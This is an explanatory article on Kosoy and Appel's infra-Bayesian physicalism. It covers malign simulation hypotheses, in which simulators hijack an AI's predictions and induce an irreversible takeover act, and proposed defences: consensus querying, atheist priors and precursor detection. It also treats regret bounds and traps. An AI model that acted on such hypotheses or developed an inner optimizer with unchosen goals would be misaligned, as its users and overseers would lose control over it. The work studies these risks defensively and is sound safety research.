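### Would a Cartesian agent learn physicalism anyway?

There is some reason to expect an ordinary agent to arrive at physicalism by itself, in which case all this matters less. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel's theory is equivalent to a Cartesian theory with an unusual prior, and the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to everything that any computable prior gives weight to. AIXI might therefore find physicalism among its hypotheses and behave accordingly.

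Kosoy and Appel reply that a description of this unusual prior has to include the agent's source code, and also its loss function if some hypotheses contain several copies of the agent. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code. A computable agent does, but its intelligence, measured against the Solomonoff prior, can't exceed the length of its shortest description. A very intelligent Cartesian agent therefore has long code, so it gives physicalism very little prior weight and would need a lot of data to learn it.

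Even a lot of data might not be enough to protect an agent from a malign hypothesis. Suppose a Cartesian agent needs a million bits to specify the physicalist hypothesis but only 450 to specify the malign one. No observation reduces the malign hypothesis's advantage until the simulators attack.

The same obstacle exists in reverse. A physicalist needs its own source code to describe the Cartesian boundary, so it finds dualism improbable. Kosoy and Appel suggest that designers could measure description length relative to the agent's source code, which would put the two views on a roughly equal footing and might let Cartesian algorithms reason like physicalists. But this could also make "physics changes when Kappa's code sees black" a short hypothesis again, because referring to Kappa's code would add nothing to its length.

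By 2022 Kosoy was less certain that a Cartesian agent couldn't form physicalist hypotheses. She told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might be able to run short versions of its own source code on it and refer to those. In her toy example, AIXI has a computer with a halting oracle, which can tell whether any program ever stops. AIXI is a short program on that computer, so it can define a physicalist hypothesis in few bits. She thought this would reduce some of the problems, though an agent that starts out physicalist would keep some advantages. She also thought the theory would matter even if designers never had to build physicalism in, because anyone analysing a Cartesian agent would need to know that it might form such hypotheses.

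The Cartesian agent could also adopt a hypothesis that itself contains an intelligent agent. In a simple version that Appel considered, Kappa uses a short hypothesis about a being whose only goal is to predict Kappa's observations accurately. If attackers can work out the bridge rule for themselves, this being might be able to as well. But Appel answered that specifying a being with exactly that goal probably takes more bits than specifying laws of physics that eventually produce attackers.

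Kosoy has described a version in which the inner agent is a physicalist that tries to maximize its own likelihood as a hypothesis. This inner agent would perform worse than the agent that contains it because it has to be computationally simpler. She speculated that humans do physics this way, which might explain why our civilization took so long to start doing science properly and why it resisted the theory of evolution and the idea that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe.

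Kosoy doubted that it would make an AI safe, and wrote that it might be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The inner physicalist might resist the simulators, but it would have a goal that nobody chose. She suspected that two physicalists with the same utility function would agree, but inner physicalists inside different Cartesian agents would have different utility functions. As far as she knew, this could produce serious misalignment, though she hadn't worked out a detailed example.

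## What is meant to deal with the malign hypotheses that remain?

The malign hypotheses that remain under physicalism are those in which simulators run Kappa's code faithfully until they want to influence it. Kosoy has proposed several further defences against these. Most of them work only if the true hypothesis isn't too far behind the malign ones, and physicalism is meant to close that gap.

### Acting only on consensus

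A consensus algorithm acts only when all hypotheses above some threshold of weight agree, and otherwise asks a person. The simulators' hypothesis agrees with the true one until the crucial moment, when the disagreement makes the algorithm stop and ask. The simulators can still choose that moment, but they no longer gain by it because the person's answer refutes their hypothesis before any harm is done.

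This works only if the true hypothesis is above the threshold. If it isn't, the remaining hypotheses may all be malign, so their agreement gives no assurance that a prediction is correct.

Kosoy sketched a version for a predictor that imitates its user by giving an answer of 0 or 1 on each round. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the predictor discards everything lighter than that. The malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε. Let p₀ be the weight of the unrefuted hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the weight of those that predict 1. The predictor follows three rules:

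- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it answers 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it asks the user.

When p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, removing every malign hypothesis can't change the majority. When p₁ is 0, all the hypotheses agree, including the true one.

The questions come in two stages. At first the total weight is much larger than ε, and the predictor asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer refutes about half of the remaining weight. This stage takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer still refutes at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there can be about ε/δ more questions.

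In the Cartesian ledger, the malign hypothesis was 450 bits long and the true one 550. The predictor would ask about 450 questions in the first stage and up to 2^100 in the second. At one question per second, the second stage could last 4 × 10^22 years. If physicalism reduced the gap to 5 bits, with the malign hypothesis at 395 and the true one at 400, the first stage would take about 395 questions and the second at most about 32.

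| Lead of the malign hypotheses | Second-stage questions | If the user's answers are partly random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | about 1,000 |
| 30 bits | about 10^9 | about 10^18 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

The last column uses the square of ε/δ, the bound that Kosoy's critic from the previous section expected when malign hypotheses can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear false prediction. Nobody in the discussion proved this bound, and another reader warned that the random case can behave differently, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum.

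*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* raises the same difficulty with a gap of 500 bits. It notes that a learner that has to predict correctly or admit that it doesn't know would need "a very aggressive threshold".

Kosoy assumes that asking the user never makes a safe system unsafe, though she says people should question this. She also assumes that the predictor would be safe if its prior contained no malign hypotheses, which she finds plausible but would like to justify formally. The sketch covers an ordinary Bayesian predictor. A physicalist agent would need a different algorithm and a new proof because it evaluates whole policies over credal sets.

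The critic accepted the sketch for the simple case but thought it would be hard to use in practice. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and he expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. Checking for consensus could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy replied that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, yet it models both its own world and the world it attacks. One of her ideas was to train a second model to make the opposite prediction each time, then compare how hard the two were to train. She called her ideas "nowhere near the solution".

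He also worried that many aligned systems might all stop to ask at once. Kosoy would avoid this by starting with a single AI project that works out how to organize the world, rather than with trillions of robots waiting for instructions.

### Would the user believe the simulators too?

Another critic asked Kosoy whether she would come to believe the attackers' story herself if she spent enough time on metacosmology. If she would, it is hard to say that the AI has made a mistake in believing it, and if she wouldn't, it is unclear why a sensible AI would.

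Kosoy answered that the case for suspecting a simulation depends on who is considering it. Someone in the position of a "Holy One", on whom the fate of a world depends, has reason to suspect a simulation. A milkmaid in the same world has less reason, because nobody would bother to target her. If she does suspect one, she will probably suspect different simulators, who are interested in milkmaids. An AI in a pivotal position and its user can therefore share nearly all their evidence and still disagree.

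On AXRP, Kosoy described this as a failure of Aumann agreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), the two probabilities are equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Suppose Alice thinks a bridge has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and Bob thinks 60 per cent. When they share these figures, each learns something about the other's evidence. They may both revise several times, but they can't end up with different figures that are common knowledge.

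Cartesian agents don't meet the condition of a common prior. Kappa and its user could have priors with the same definition, but "my next observation" refers to input from a camera in one and from a pair of eyes in the other, so the same simulation can be a short hypothesis for Kappa and a very long one for its user.

Kosoy conjectures that something like Aumann's theorem holds for physicalists, whose hypotheses don't favour anyone's point of view. Her most detailed version says that two agents reach compatible beliefs, however complicated it is to translate between their viewpoints, under these conditions:

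- They live in the same physical universe.
- Each can see what the other sees.
- Neither has a privileged location in that universe.
- Their priors are similar.
- Their utility functions are similar, though she isn't sure that this is necessary.

She supposes that simulators in universe A want to influence Alice, who watches Bob closely. To reproduce what Alice sees, they have to simulate Bob. If Bob is a physicalist, he counts every place that runs his program, so he should expect to experience the simulation too, even though the simulators built it for Alice. She concludes that Alice and Bob should give universe A similar credence.

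The argument is weakest where the simulators need only a crude copy of Bob. An AI that knows its user only through typed messages might not notice that a much simpler program was writing them, and the real Bob wouldn't recognize that program as himself. Kosoy is unsure whether this would work, since the copy must be good enough to fool the AI.

The fair counterfactual seems to add a problem, because a physicalist counts a history as its own experience only if the universe ran its code at every earlier step. Simulators who run Kappa from its first observation could start Bob's simulation on the day he switches Kappa on, with his earlier memories already in place. Kappa would count that simulation among its experiences, but a physicalist Bob would not. Kosoy's argument holds if the simulators run Bob's whole life, as they would if they simulated our universe from the beginning.

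There isn't yet a precise statement to prove. A physicalist agent chooses one policy in advance and never updates, so it has no posterior in the usual sense. Kosoy says only that the two agents' beliefs should become similar in some "behaviorist" sense. A theorem would need to define that sense and specify how similar the priors must be and how much each agent must see of the other.

Kosoy has also sketched a prior that might produce agreement between agents while keeping bridge rules. It draws the physics from a simplicity prior and the bridge rule separately, as a random finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states). The number of states comes from a distribution with a very large average, so needing a complicated bridge rule puts the true hypothesis at little disadvantage to the malign one. She hoped for a theorem that two agents using this prior, in the same universe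 and with roughly the same information, would have similar beliefs.

The critic had considered something similar and found that it favoured giant universes that run every possible computation, where the bridge rule only has to pick out the right one. Kosoy answered that complexity in the bridge rule also lowers a hypothesis's probability. She estimated that a program of n bits hidden in a random automaton with m states has a probability of about m^−n, far below the 2^−n it would get as part of the physics. With 1,000 states and a program of 100 bits, that is about 2^−1,000 instead of 2^−100. Her estimate answers the objection about giant universes, but the theorem itself is still missing.

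### Metacosmology and the atheist prior

Designers might use metacosmology for defence, by working out which simulators are likely and allowing for their influence. The first critic favoured a version of this that he called epistemic competitiveness, in which the AI should reason at least as well as anyone inside its hypotheses. If simulators notice that a class of decisions is especially important and simulate only those, the AI should notice this too, and care more about its real decision when that decision belongs to the class. This would cancel the advantage that simulators get from choosing their targets. He thought an AI without this ability would be in trouble for other reasons. Kosoy said she didn't understand the proposal, and he offered no algorithm for it in that exchange.

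Teaching Kappa better metacosmology, the study of its likely simulators, would also make the attack easier, because Mu can influence Kappa only if Kappa can predict what Mu wants. Kappa may learn the subject even if its designers don't teach it.

The second critic doubted that this is much of a danger, because he found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument from metacosmology. Kosoy thought the critic felt that way only because nobody knows the subject yet, and that a mature theory might explain enough about our physics to justify high confidence.

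An "atheist prior" would exclude hypotheses in which simulators are responsible for our world. Kosoy holds that designers have some control over what an AI can believe, because any code they write works well for some hypotheses and badly for others. The second critic proposed shaping the AI's motivation instead, so that it wouldn't want to rebuild its whole picture of the world on reasoning about simulators. Kosoy could imagine a training method for this but said it was "not trivial".

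The exclusion is hard to write down. Malign hypotheses need not mention the simulators who evolve in them, so a filter would have to work out what happens in each universe. It would also have to accept the true hypothesis, in which intelligent beings, namely Kappa's engineers, did create Kappa. And if we live in a simulation, an atheist prior excludes the truth, so no amount of evidence could correct the AI.

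### Finding the user among the AI's creators

Kosoy's most ambitious proposal, which she describes as informal, includes a filter that tries to tell engineers from simulators. She first called the proposal PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", then Physicalist Superimitation, and more recently Computational Superimitation. The AI works out its user's goals from the user's own program and pursues them more effectively than the user could, for example because it has faster hardware.

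She counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes its user's utility function, judged by the user's beliefs. The AI may have more evidence than the user, but it should start from similar beliefs. By this standard, an AI is misaligned if it adopts the right values but then believes a simulation hypothesis that its user would reject.

The later version of the proposal has four main steps:

1. Under each hypothesis, find all the agents that the universe runs.
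2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to score the outcomes under that hypothesis.

The AI can already use the bridge transform to determine which programs are running. Kosoy proposes a numerical measure of agency to decide which of them are agents. A program scores highly if it does well by some utility function and prior, and interpreting it that way isn't contrived. A utility function that simply rewards a program for whatever it does would normally count as contrived.

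The measure needs more work. A reader pointed out that a short program could search for good actions by brute force, optimize very strongly and still get a low score, because a program's score can't be much higher than its length. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic measure to take running time into account. She had also conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent nearly determines its utility function. After another reader questioned this, she acknowledged that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it. It fails because an agent's behaviour can remain optimal when its utility function changes only in situations that follow an action it never takes.

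In the original version, the AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. More exactly, H is a precursor of Kappa under a hypothesis if H could have followed a policy under which the universe never runs Kappa's code. For example, an engineer who could have cancelled the project would be a precursor.

Mu also counts as a precursor, because if Mu had decided not to run the simulation, nothing in Mu's universe would have run Kappa's code. An AI that served all its precursors would therefore serve Mu without Mu having to threaten it.

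Kosoy therefore proposed to sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant ones, and to discard every hypothesis that has a malign precursor. The classifier must count humans as benign and the non-human agents in Kappa's real past, such as animals and earlier AIs, as irrelevant. It must also find at least one malign precursor in most of the malign hypotheses, measured by weight. It could use each agent's score for agency, its computing resources and a rough model of humans from neuroscience. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because that requires knowledge from outside computer science.

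Filtering out most of the malign hypotheses' weight may not be enough. Suppose they have a lead of 50 bits over the true hypothesis and the filter removes 99.9 per cent of their weight. The lead shrinks by only about 10 bits, to 40. With a lead of 5 bits, the same filter would leave them with about 3 per cent as much weight as the true hypothesis. An imperfect filter therefore needs physicalism, or something else, to have removed most of the lead already.

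The definition of a precursor also has a gap when a hypothesis makes it certain that H creates Kappa. The AI then can't meaningfully suppose that H does otherwise, because no contribution in the credal set gives that case any weight. Kosoy suggested using less specific versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open and aren't much harder to describe.

To pick out the user, Kosoy imagines that the AI starts up in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. The two influence each other more quickly and closely than the AI and any other agent do. The AI can detect this by supposing that one agent acts at random and measuring how much the other's observations reveal about those actions. It infers values only from the user as they were before it influenced them, so it has no incentive to change them. Kosoy warned that the filter is still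 needed, since simulators might arrange for one of themselves to count as the user.

Kosoy has also suggested that the filter might be unnecessary if the agreement conjecture is true. The AI would then keep only hypotheses that contain the user and that the user should also find credible, and it would serve the user under each of them. But this requires the user to reason like a physicalist, and Kosoy considers it unclear whether the user does. The user's prior must also be close to the AI's. Small differences wouldn't matter if the AI could always learn from its mistakes, but they might if some mistakes are irreversible.

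If the theorem requires the AI and the user to have similar utility functions, there is a further problem, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user. The theorem might then show only that the two will share a utility function if they already do. Kosoy thought this could make the result "a useless tautology", though she hoped the circularity might resolve favourably, as it does for some programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other.

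One reader asked whether all the danger lies in the hypotheses, since a practical AI would use complicated shortcuts to update its beliefs, and a harmful optimizer might arise in those shortcuts. Kosoy replied that the AI she has in mind would use an algorithm that mathematicians have proved, or at least conjectured, to converge on the correct hypothesis with high probability. The reader accepted this, but it means the proposal protects only an AI built on such an algorithm. Even then, the original theory limits which of the user's values the AI could adopt.

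### What if the simulation hypothesis is right?

Kosoy once gave a reason not to worry even if all these measures fail. She argued that we are almost certainly in a simulation if a simulation hypothesis strongly compresses our laws of physics, though she later withdrew that argument. If we are in a simulation, she wrote, AI risk is the least of our troubles, because the simulators will probably switch everything off once they have what they need.

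Position-dependence undermines this argument when it is applied to Cartesian agents, because a story that convinces Kappa may give Kappa's user no reason to believe it. If the agreement conjecture is true, this objection doesn't apply to physicalists, so the argument is stronger for them.

Even then, being in a simulation wouldn't be a reason to neglect AI safety. If the simulators will switch everything off whatever we do, our choices matter mainly in the case where nobody is simulating us. Matolcsi thinks we should weight each possibility by how much depends on our decision, which would mean the designers should plan for that case.

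The best reply came from the first critic, and it applies to physicalists too. The argument assumes that the prior in the machine closely matches our own, but a designer can use a prediction algorithm without believing everything it implies. The best predictor that fits on a given computer might work by modelling only the important aspects of reality, and we could rely on its predictions without thinking that reality works that way. He added that the prior might leave out facts about logic that the simulators learned as they evolved, or contain a philosophical mistake that they had noticed and we hadn't. Our errors in writing down the prior could then raise the probability it gives to the simulators without being evidence that they exist.

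Kosoy answered that if we don't endorse an algorithm's predictions, either we are wrong or we should use a different algorithm. She thinks a "good enough" match is achievable, much as two reasonable programming languages give similar versions of the Solomonoff prior. The match might have to be very close, though, because the critic's limit of about 30 bits is less than four bytes of program. The Game of Life takes 90 bytes more in one language than in another. Most such differences may lengthen the true and malign hypotheses equally, but a net difference of four bytes between them would exceed the limit.

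## How much performance do worst-case beliefs give up?

An agent that plans for the worst case can lose a lot even when nobody attacks it, because it turns down opportunities that would have turned out well. Learning theorists measure such losses as regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and some benchmark. The infra-Bayesian benchmark is lower than the ordinary one, so an agent can meet it and still do badly.

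### Two kinds of regret

Both kinds of regret are easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice named after slot machines. On each of N rounds, the agent picks an option and receives a reward. In the ordinary version, each option x has a fixed average reward E(x), which the agent doesn't know. Its regret is

N × max_x E(x) − (the agent's expected total reward).

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaces the fixed distribution behind each option with a credal set. Under a hypothesis H, an imaginary adversary called nature picks a distribution from the set H(x) on every round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Infra-Bayesian regret is

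N × max_x min_{μ ∈ H(x)} E_μ[reward] − min_ν (the agent's expected total reward against ν),

where ν ranges over all the ways nature can behave without leaving the credal sets. If every credal set has one member, the two definitions agree.

Suppose a bet costs 0.5 and pays 1 with a probability that the agent knows only to lie between 0.4 and 0.9. Accepting has an expected gain between −0.1 and 0.4, and declining always gives 0. The maximin agent declines. If the true probability is 0.8, the two simplest policies compare as follows:

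| Per round | Always decline | Always accept |
|---|---|---|
| Actual expected gain | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary regret | 0.3 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian regret | 0 | 0.1 |

The two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. Over a thousand rounds, the agent that declines forgoes 300, yet its infra-Bayesian regret is zero. It would still decline after watching other people take the bet, because even after 800 wins in a thousand rounds, its hypothesis allows nature to choose a 0.4 probability of winning the next round.

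Kosoy calls this a "weaker notion of regret" and accepts it in order to assume less about the world. A third measure compares the agent with the best single option in hindsight. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, keep that regret to the order of √(KN) for K options over N rounds. With only two options, such an algorithm would soon learn to accept the bet, without any hypothesis about the probability. So an unpredictable world doesn't by itself force an agent to give up 0.3 a round.

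Low hindsight regret is much harder to guarantee in larger problems. The guarantee worsens as the number of options grows, unless rewards depend on the options in some regular way, such as linearly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems where each decision affects the next and every algorithm's hindsight regret grows exponentially with the number of steps.

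One of Kosoy's examples shows where the weaker benchmark is useful. A city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day to minimize waiting time. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their expected total number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration passes some threshold, so waiting time needn't vary smoothly with the settings, and there are infinitely many possible settings. The city can still learn this expected total and find the settings that work best under the worst split.

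### Learning to accept the bet

The agent in the betting example can do better if it also considers a sharper hypothesis, under which the probability of a payout is always between 0.7 and 0.9. Accepting is then worth at least 0.2 a round. If the true probability is 0.8, both hypotheses are true because both allow that value. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret against every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The agent must therefore earn at least about 0.2 a round in the long run, which means accepting at least two-thirds of the time. A hypothesis that fixed the probability at exactly 0.8 would raise the guarantee to 0.3 a round.

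To learn this way, the agent has to risk some losses. Suppose it sees the result of a bet only when it accepts, and it accepts until losses outnumber wins by ten, then declines for good. Each win gains 0.5 and each loss costs 0.5, so its net loss can never exceed 5. If nature keeps the probability of winning at 0.4, the agent reaches that limit after about fifty rounds on average. If the sharper hypothesis is true, the chance that the agent ever stops accepting is at most (0.3/0.7)^10, or about 1 in 4,800. At a true probability of 0.8, the chance is about one in a million.

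The agent therefore loses at most 5 in the trial, and if the true probability is 0.8, it gains almost 300 over a thousand rounds. A longer horizon requires a larger reserve, because the agent forfeits more if it gives up by mistake. To keep the chance of that mistake below one in a million over a million rounds, the agent needs to tolerate 17 more losses than wins, so it risks 8.5 instead of 5. In this example, the reserve grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

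An infra-Bayesian agent's prior determines whether it starts the trial. Over a thousand rounds, the trial is worth about 200 in the worst case under the sharper hypothesis and about −5 under the wider one. An agent using Kosoy and Appel's weighted rule therefore prefers starting the trial to declining it if the sharper hypothesis has more than about 2.4 per cent of the weight. If the weight is much lower, the agent may never start, and so never collect the evidence that would have changed its mind.

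A designer can't avoid the problem by adding every possible sharp hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior under which every environment is possible. Adding a moderate number of hypotheses gives up little performance, though. The corresponding term in Appel and Kosoy's bound is ln(2K/δ), where K is now the number of hypotheses and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ at 0.01, going from two hypotheses to a thousand only raises this term from 6 to 12.

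The harder requirement is that a sharp hypothesis must be true. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so a theorem that compares the agent with it provides no useful guarantee. Infra-Bayesian guarantees are therefore valuable only if the world has regularities that the agent can represent and that are strong enough to support a good plan. People often benefit from good luck that they can neither predict nor control, but the benchmark doesn't count it.

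### What the theorems guarantee

Kosoy's main theorem covers credal sets defined by linear equations on the expected outcome, as in the traffic example. It also requires the hypotheses to form a family with a limited number of parameters. Her algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, and repeats the best option under that hypothesis until it has enough data to shorten the list. The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. The agent does well if this optimism is justified and otherwise learns something.

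The resulting regret grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound depends on four other quantities:

- Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses.
- W is the number of independent linear conditions that each hypothesis imposes.
- R measures how unevenly the conditions respond to changes in the hypothesis.
- s is the sine of an angle between the credal sets and the boundary of the space of outcomes. It is small when a credal set only grazes that boundary.

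Appel and Kosoy improve this bound and also treat episodic reinforcement learning. In each episode, the agent moves between S states for H steps, choosing one of A actions at each step, and then starts again. Each action in each state has a credal set over rewards and next states. The table gives the part of each bound that grows with N, the number of rounds or episodes, omitting logarithmic factors.

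| Setting | Result | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with linear credal sets | Kosoy | R Z² W^(5/6) √N / s |
| The same | Appel and Kosoy | R Z (1 + 1/s) √(WN) |
| Episodic reinforcement learning | Best earlier bound | H² (S A N²)^(1/3) |
| The same | Appel and Kosoy | H √(S³ A N) |

The last bound grows more slowly with N than the older bound above it, but faster with the number of states. One factor of H in the older bound comes from a different assumption about the size of rewards. If we drop that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the last bound becomes smaller after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for a problem with ten states and four actions.

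Both of the newer results rely on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy adapt from work on ordinary hypotheses. An agent should either earn nearly as much as the benchmark or learn something that separates the hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much regret can remain when the agent's observations hardly separate them, even if it chooses as well as possible. The main term in the regret bound is this coefficient multiplied by the number of rounds.

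The agent also needs a way to estimate what will happen. Appel and Kosoy use a kind of prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true and the market's odds are far from it, its bettor wins money on average. The bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the odds have to approach the true hypotheses.

But a prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees that an option's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward.

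### Limits on any algorithm

Lower bounds show how much of this performance loss is unavoidable. Kosoy adapts a known result to show that regret must grow at least as fast as Z√N for a family of ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case of her setting. The improved bound has the same dependence on Z and N. She also proves that bounds of this form must depend on 1/s nearly as strongly as a square root and on R at least as strongly as a cube root. It is unknown whether they must depend on W.

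The restriction to linear equations matters. The hypotheses in the betting example are inequalities, such as "the probability is at least 0.7". Inequalities cause no difficulty with two hypotheses and one bet, but Kosoy found that simple bandits with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. In one family of examples with options in D dimensions, the regret in the limiting case grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.9 for D = 21 and approaches 1 as D increases. Over a million rounds, N^0.9 is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √N.

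Appel and Kosoy give a more general test of whether a problem is learnable, meaning that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than N^p for some p below 1. No algorithm can achieve this if their coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of the permitted estimation error. Their algorithm achieves it if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power and a good enough estimator exists. Even for learnable problems, the upper and lower bounds on regret can differ. In one case, the upper bound grows as N^(3/4) and the lower bound as N^(1/2).

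### Predicting several outcomes at once

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem, without rewards or probabilities. A hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each situation, and the learner also predicts a set. Its prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and excludes every label that the true hypothesis rules out. One example is Python code, where the symbol after "2=" has to be another "=", while the symbol after "2==" could be a 3 or an x but not a #.

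A learner can therefore make two kinds of mistake. It is overconfident if its prediction leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if its prediction includes a label that the true hypothesis excludes. Counting the second kind as a mistake penalizes needlessly vague predictions. But if the true hypothesis is itself vague, a learner makes no mistake by being equally vague.

In ordinary online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to the number of rounds N. Kosoy proves that when hypotheses are sets, this number can also grow roughly as √N. She assumes finitely many labels and that some hypothesis in the class is true. Her preliminary attempts to remove the second assumption suggest that the classical methods don't carry over.

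Even with finitely many hypotheses, ambiguity can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. With 1,024 hypotheses that each predict a single label, an optimal learner makes at most 10 mistakes, because it can halve the number of remaining hypotheses with each mistake. With 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses, it may make as many as 1,023.

That figure comes from a class in which each hypothesis requires the label to be 1 in one situation and allows either 0 or 1 in all others. If a learner answers "0 or 1" in that one situation and then sees a 1, it has made an underconfident mistake but can't tell, because a 1 is possible in the other situations too. Similarly, an agent that declines a bet without seeing the result can't tell whether declining was a mistake.

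### The cost of computing the policy

All these bounds count rounds, losses or mistakes, and don't measure how long the agent takes to choose. Kosoy leaves computing time out of her analysis and lists it as a problem for future work. Appel and Kosoy say that their reinforcement learning algorithm isn't efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm could achieve regret of order √N in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

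The paper mentions an efficient algorithm for a related problem, in which an agent plays repeated games against an opponent and the agent's regret also grows as √N. But the algorithm requires the agent to observe the opponent's moves. In the infra-Bayesian setting the opponent is nature, which moves by choosing a distribution from the credal set, and the agent normally can't see which one it chose.

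The computation required can be enormous even when the amount of data is reasonable. Suppose the agent considers all 2^400 hypotheses of 400 bits. With δ at 0.01, ln(2K/δ) is only about 283, so the estimator doesn't need an unreasonable amount of data. But the prediction market keeps a separate bettor for each hypothesis, so it needs more than 10^120 bettors. The optimal algorithm in Kosoy's work on ambiguous predictions also requires a lot of computation, because it compares every possible set of labels on every round. With 20 labels, there are more than a million sets, and evaluating each one requires a further calculation over all the remaining hypotheses.

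A real system could at best approximate an infra-Bayesian agent, and the same is true of a Bayesian one. Kosoy guesses that a better understanding of the ideal would still give useful insights into real systems. The regret theorems don't show how much of the guarantee would hold for an approximate agent.

### Traps

A trap is an action that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve. Traps are a problem for any theory of learning by trial and error.

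An agent faces two buttons, and its first press determines its rewards for all N rounds. In one world, the left button gives a reward of 1 every round and the right button gives 0. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before it presses. If it presses left with probability q, its expected regret is (1 − q)N in the first world and qN in the second. At least one of these is N/2 or more, so no policy has low regret in both worlds.

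Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming the agent can always recover. In a bandit, the same options with the same credal sets are available on every round. In episodic reinforcement learning, a mistake can ruin an episode, but the next one starts afresh. Kosoy said it was fairly clear that something like the absence of traps is sufficient for infra-Bayesian learning. Her example was a finite set of hypotheses under which time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them. Some readers thought the conditions for learning were still wide open, and she agreed that they need more work.

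Malign hypotheses depend on the kind of action that these assumptions exclude. In the earlier example with three acts, the attackers' irreversible act was worth 1 in the malign world, while the best act in the true world was worth 0.8. An algorithm that is optimistic about hypotheses, like Kosoy's, would try the malign hypothesis first because its best act has the highest value. The hypothesis's small prior weight wouldn't prevent this, since the algorithm considers every hypothesis that still fits the data. In a bandit, the agent would discard the hypothesis after a few rounds of lower rewards than it predicted, but the agent gets no further rounds if the act hands control to the simulators.

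Even a cautious algorithm could satisfy these bounds and still fall into the trap. The attackers need only one round, and a bound of order √N over a million rounds permits a loss equivalent to about a thousand rounds.

Infra-Bayesian regret may also leave out this loss. Suppose every option yields 0.01 a round once the attackers have taken over. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a true hypothesis has to cover what each option can do after any history, including those that include the takeover. So every true hypothesis must allow a reward of 0.01 for every option, and the best guaranteed reward, which is the benchmark for regret, can't be higher than 0.01. An agent that takes the irreversible act on the first round and earns 0.01 from then on meets this benchmark, although it could have earned 0.8 a round. Regret left out a smaller loss for the same reason when the agent declined the bet.

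Hypotheses that represent whether the takeover has happened would restore the higher benchmark, but then the argument about the two buttons applies. To overcome this problem, the agent needs a way to learn about the act without trying it. It could learn from Cohen and Hutter's mentor or from the user whom Kosoy's consensus algorithm consults, but the regret theorems of 2024 and 2025 include neither a mentor nor such a user.

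## What must a physicalist agent value?

Worst-case beliefs limit what a physicalist agent can value, as well as reducing its reward. In the original 2021 theory, running more computations in the universe can never increase the agent's loss, a rule Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The agent can prefer that the universe run one program instead of another, but it can't prefer that a program not run at all, even if the program simulates someone in agony.

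### Why unseen computations restrict the agent's values

The bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program, but it can't show that the universe doesn't run one. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it has to account for every harmful program that might be running undetected.

Suppose program P simulates a person in agony, and the designers set the agent's loss at 0.9 if the universe runs P and 0.2 if it doesn't. The agent can press a button that wrecks the only computer that would ever run P. If the agent presses it, nothing physical in its hypothesis depends on P's output, but the bridge transform still allows P to be running. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.9 whether or not the agent presses the button, so if pressing adds even 0.01 to the loss, the agent lets P run.

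Proposition 3.1 in Kosoy and Appel's article covers the general case. The loss L depends on the computational universe y and on the set α of computational universes that the physical world doesn't rule out. For any L, define

L^max(y, α) = the highest value of L(y, β) over all subsets β of α that contain y.

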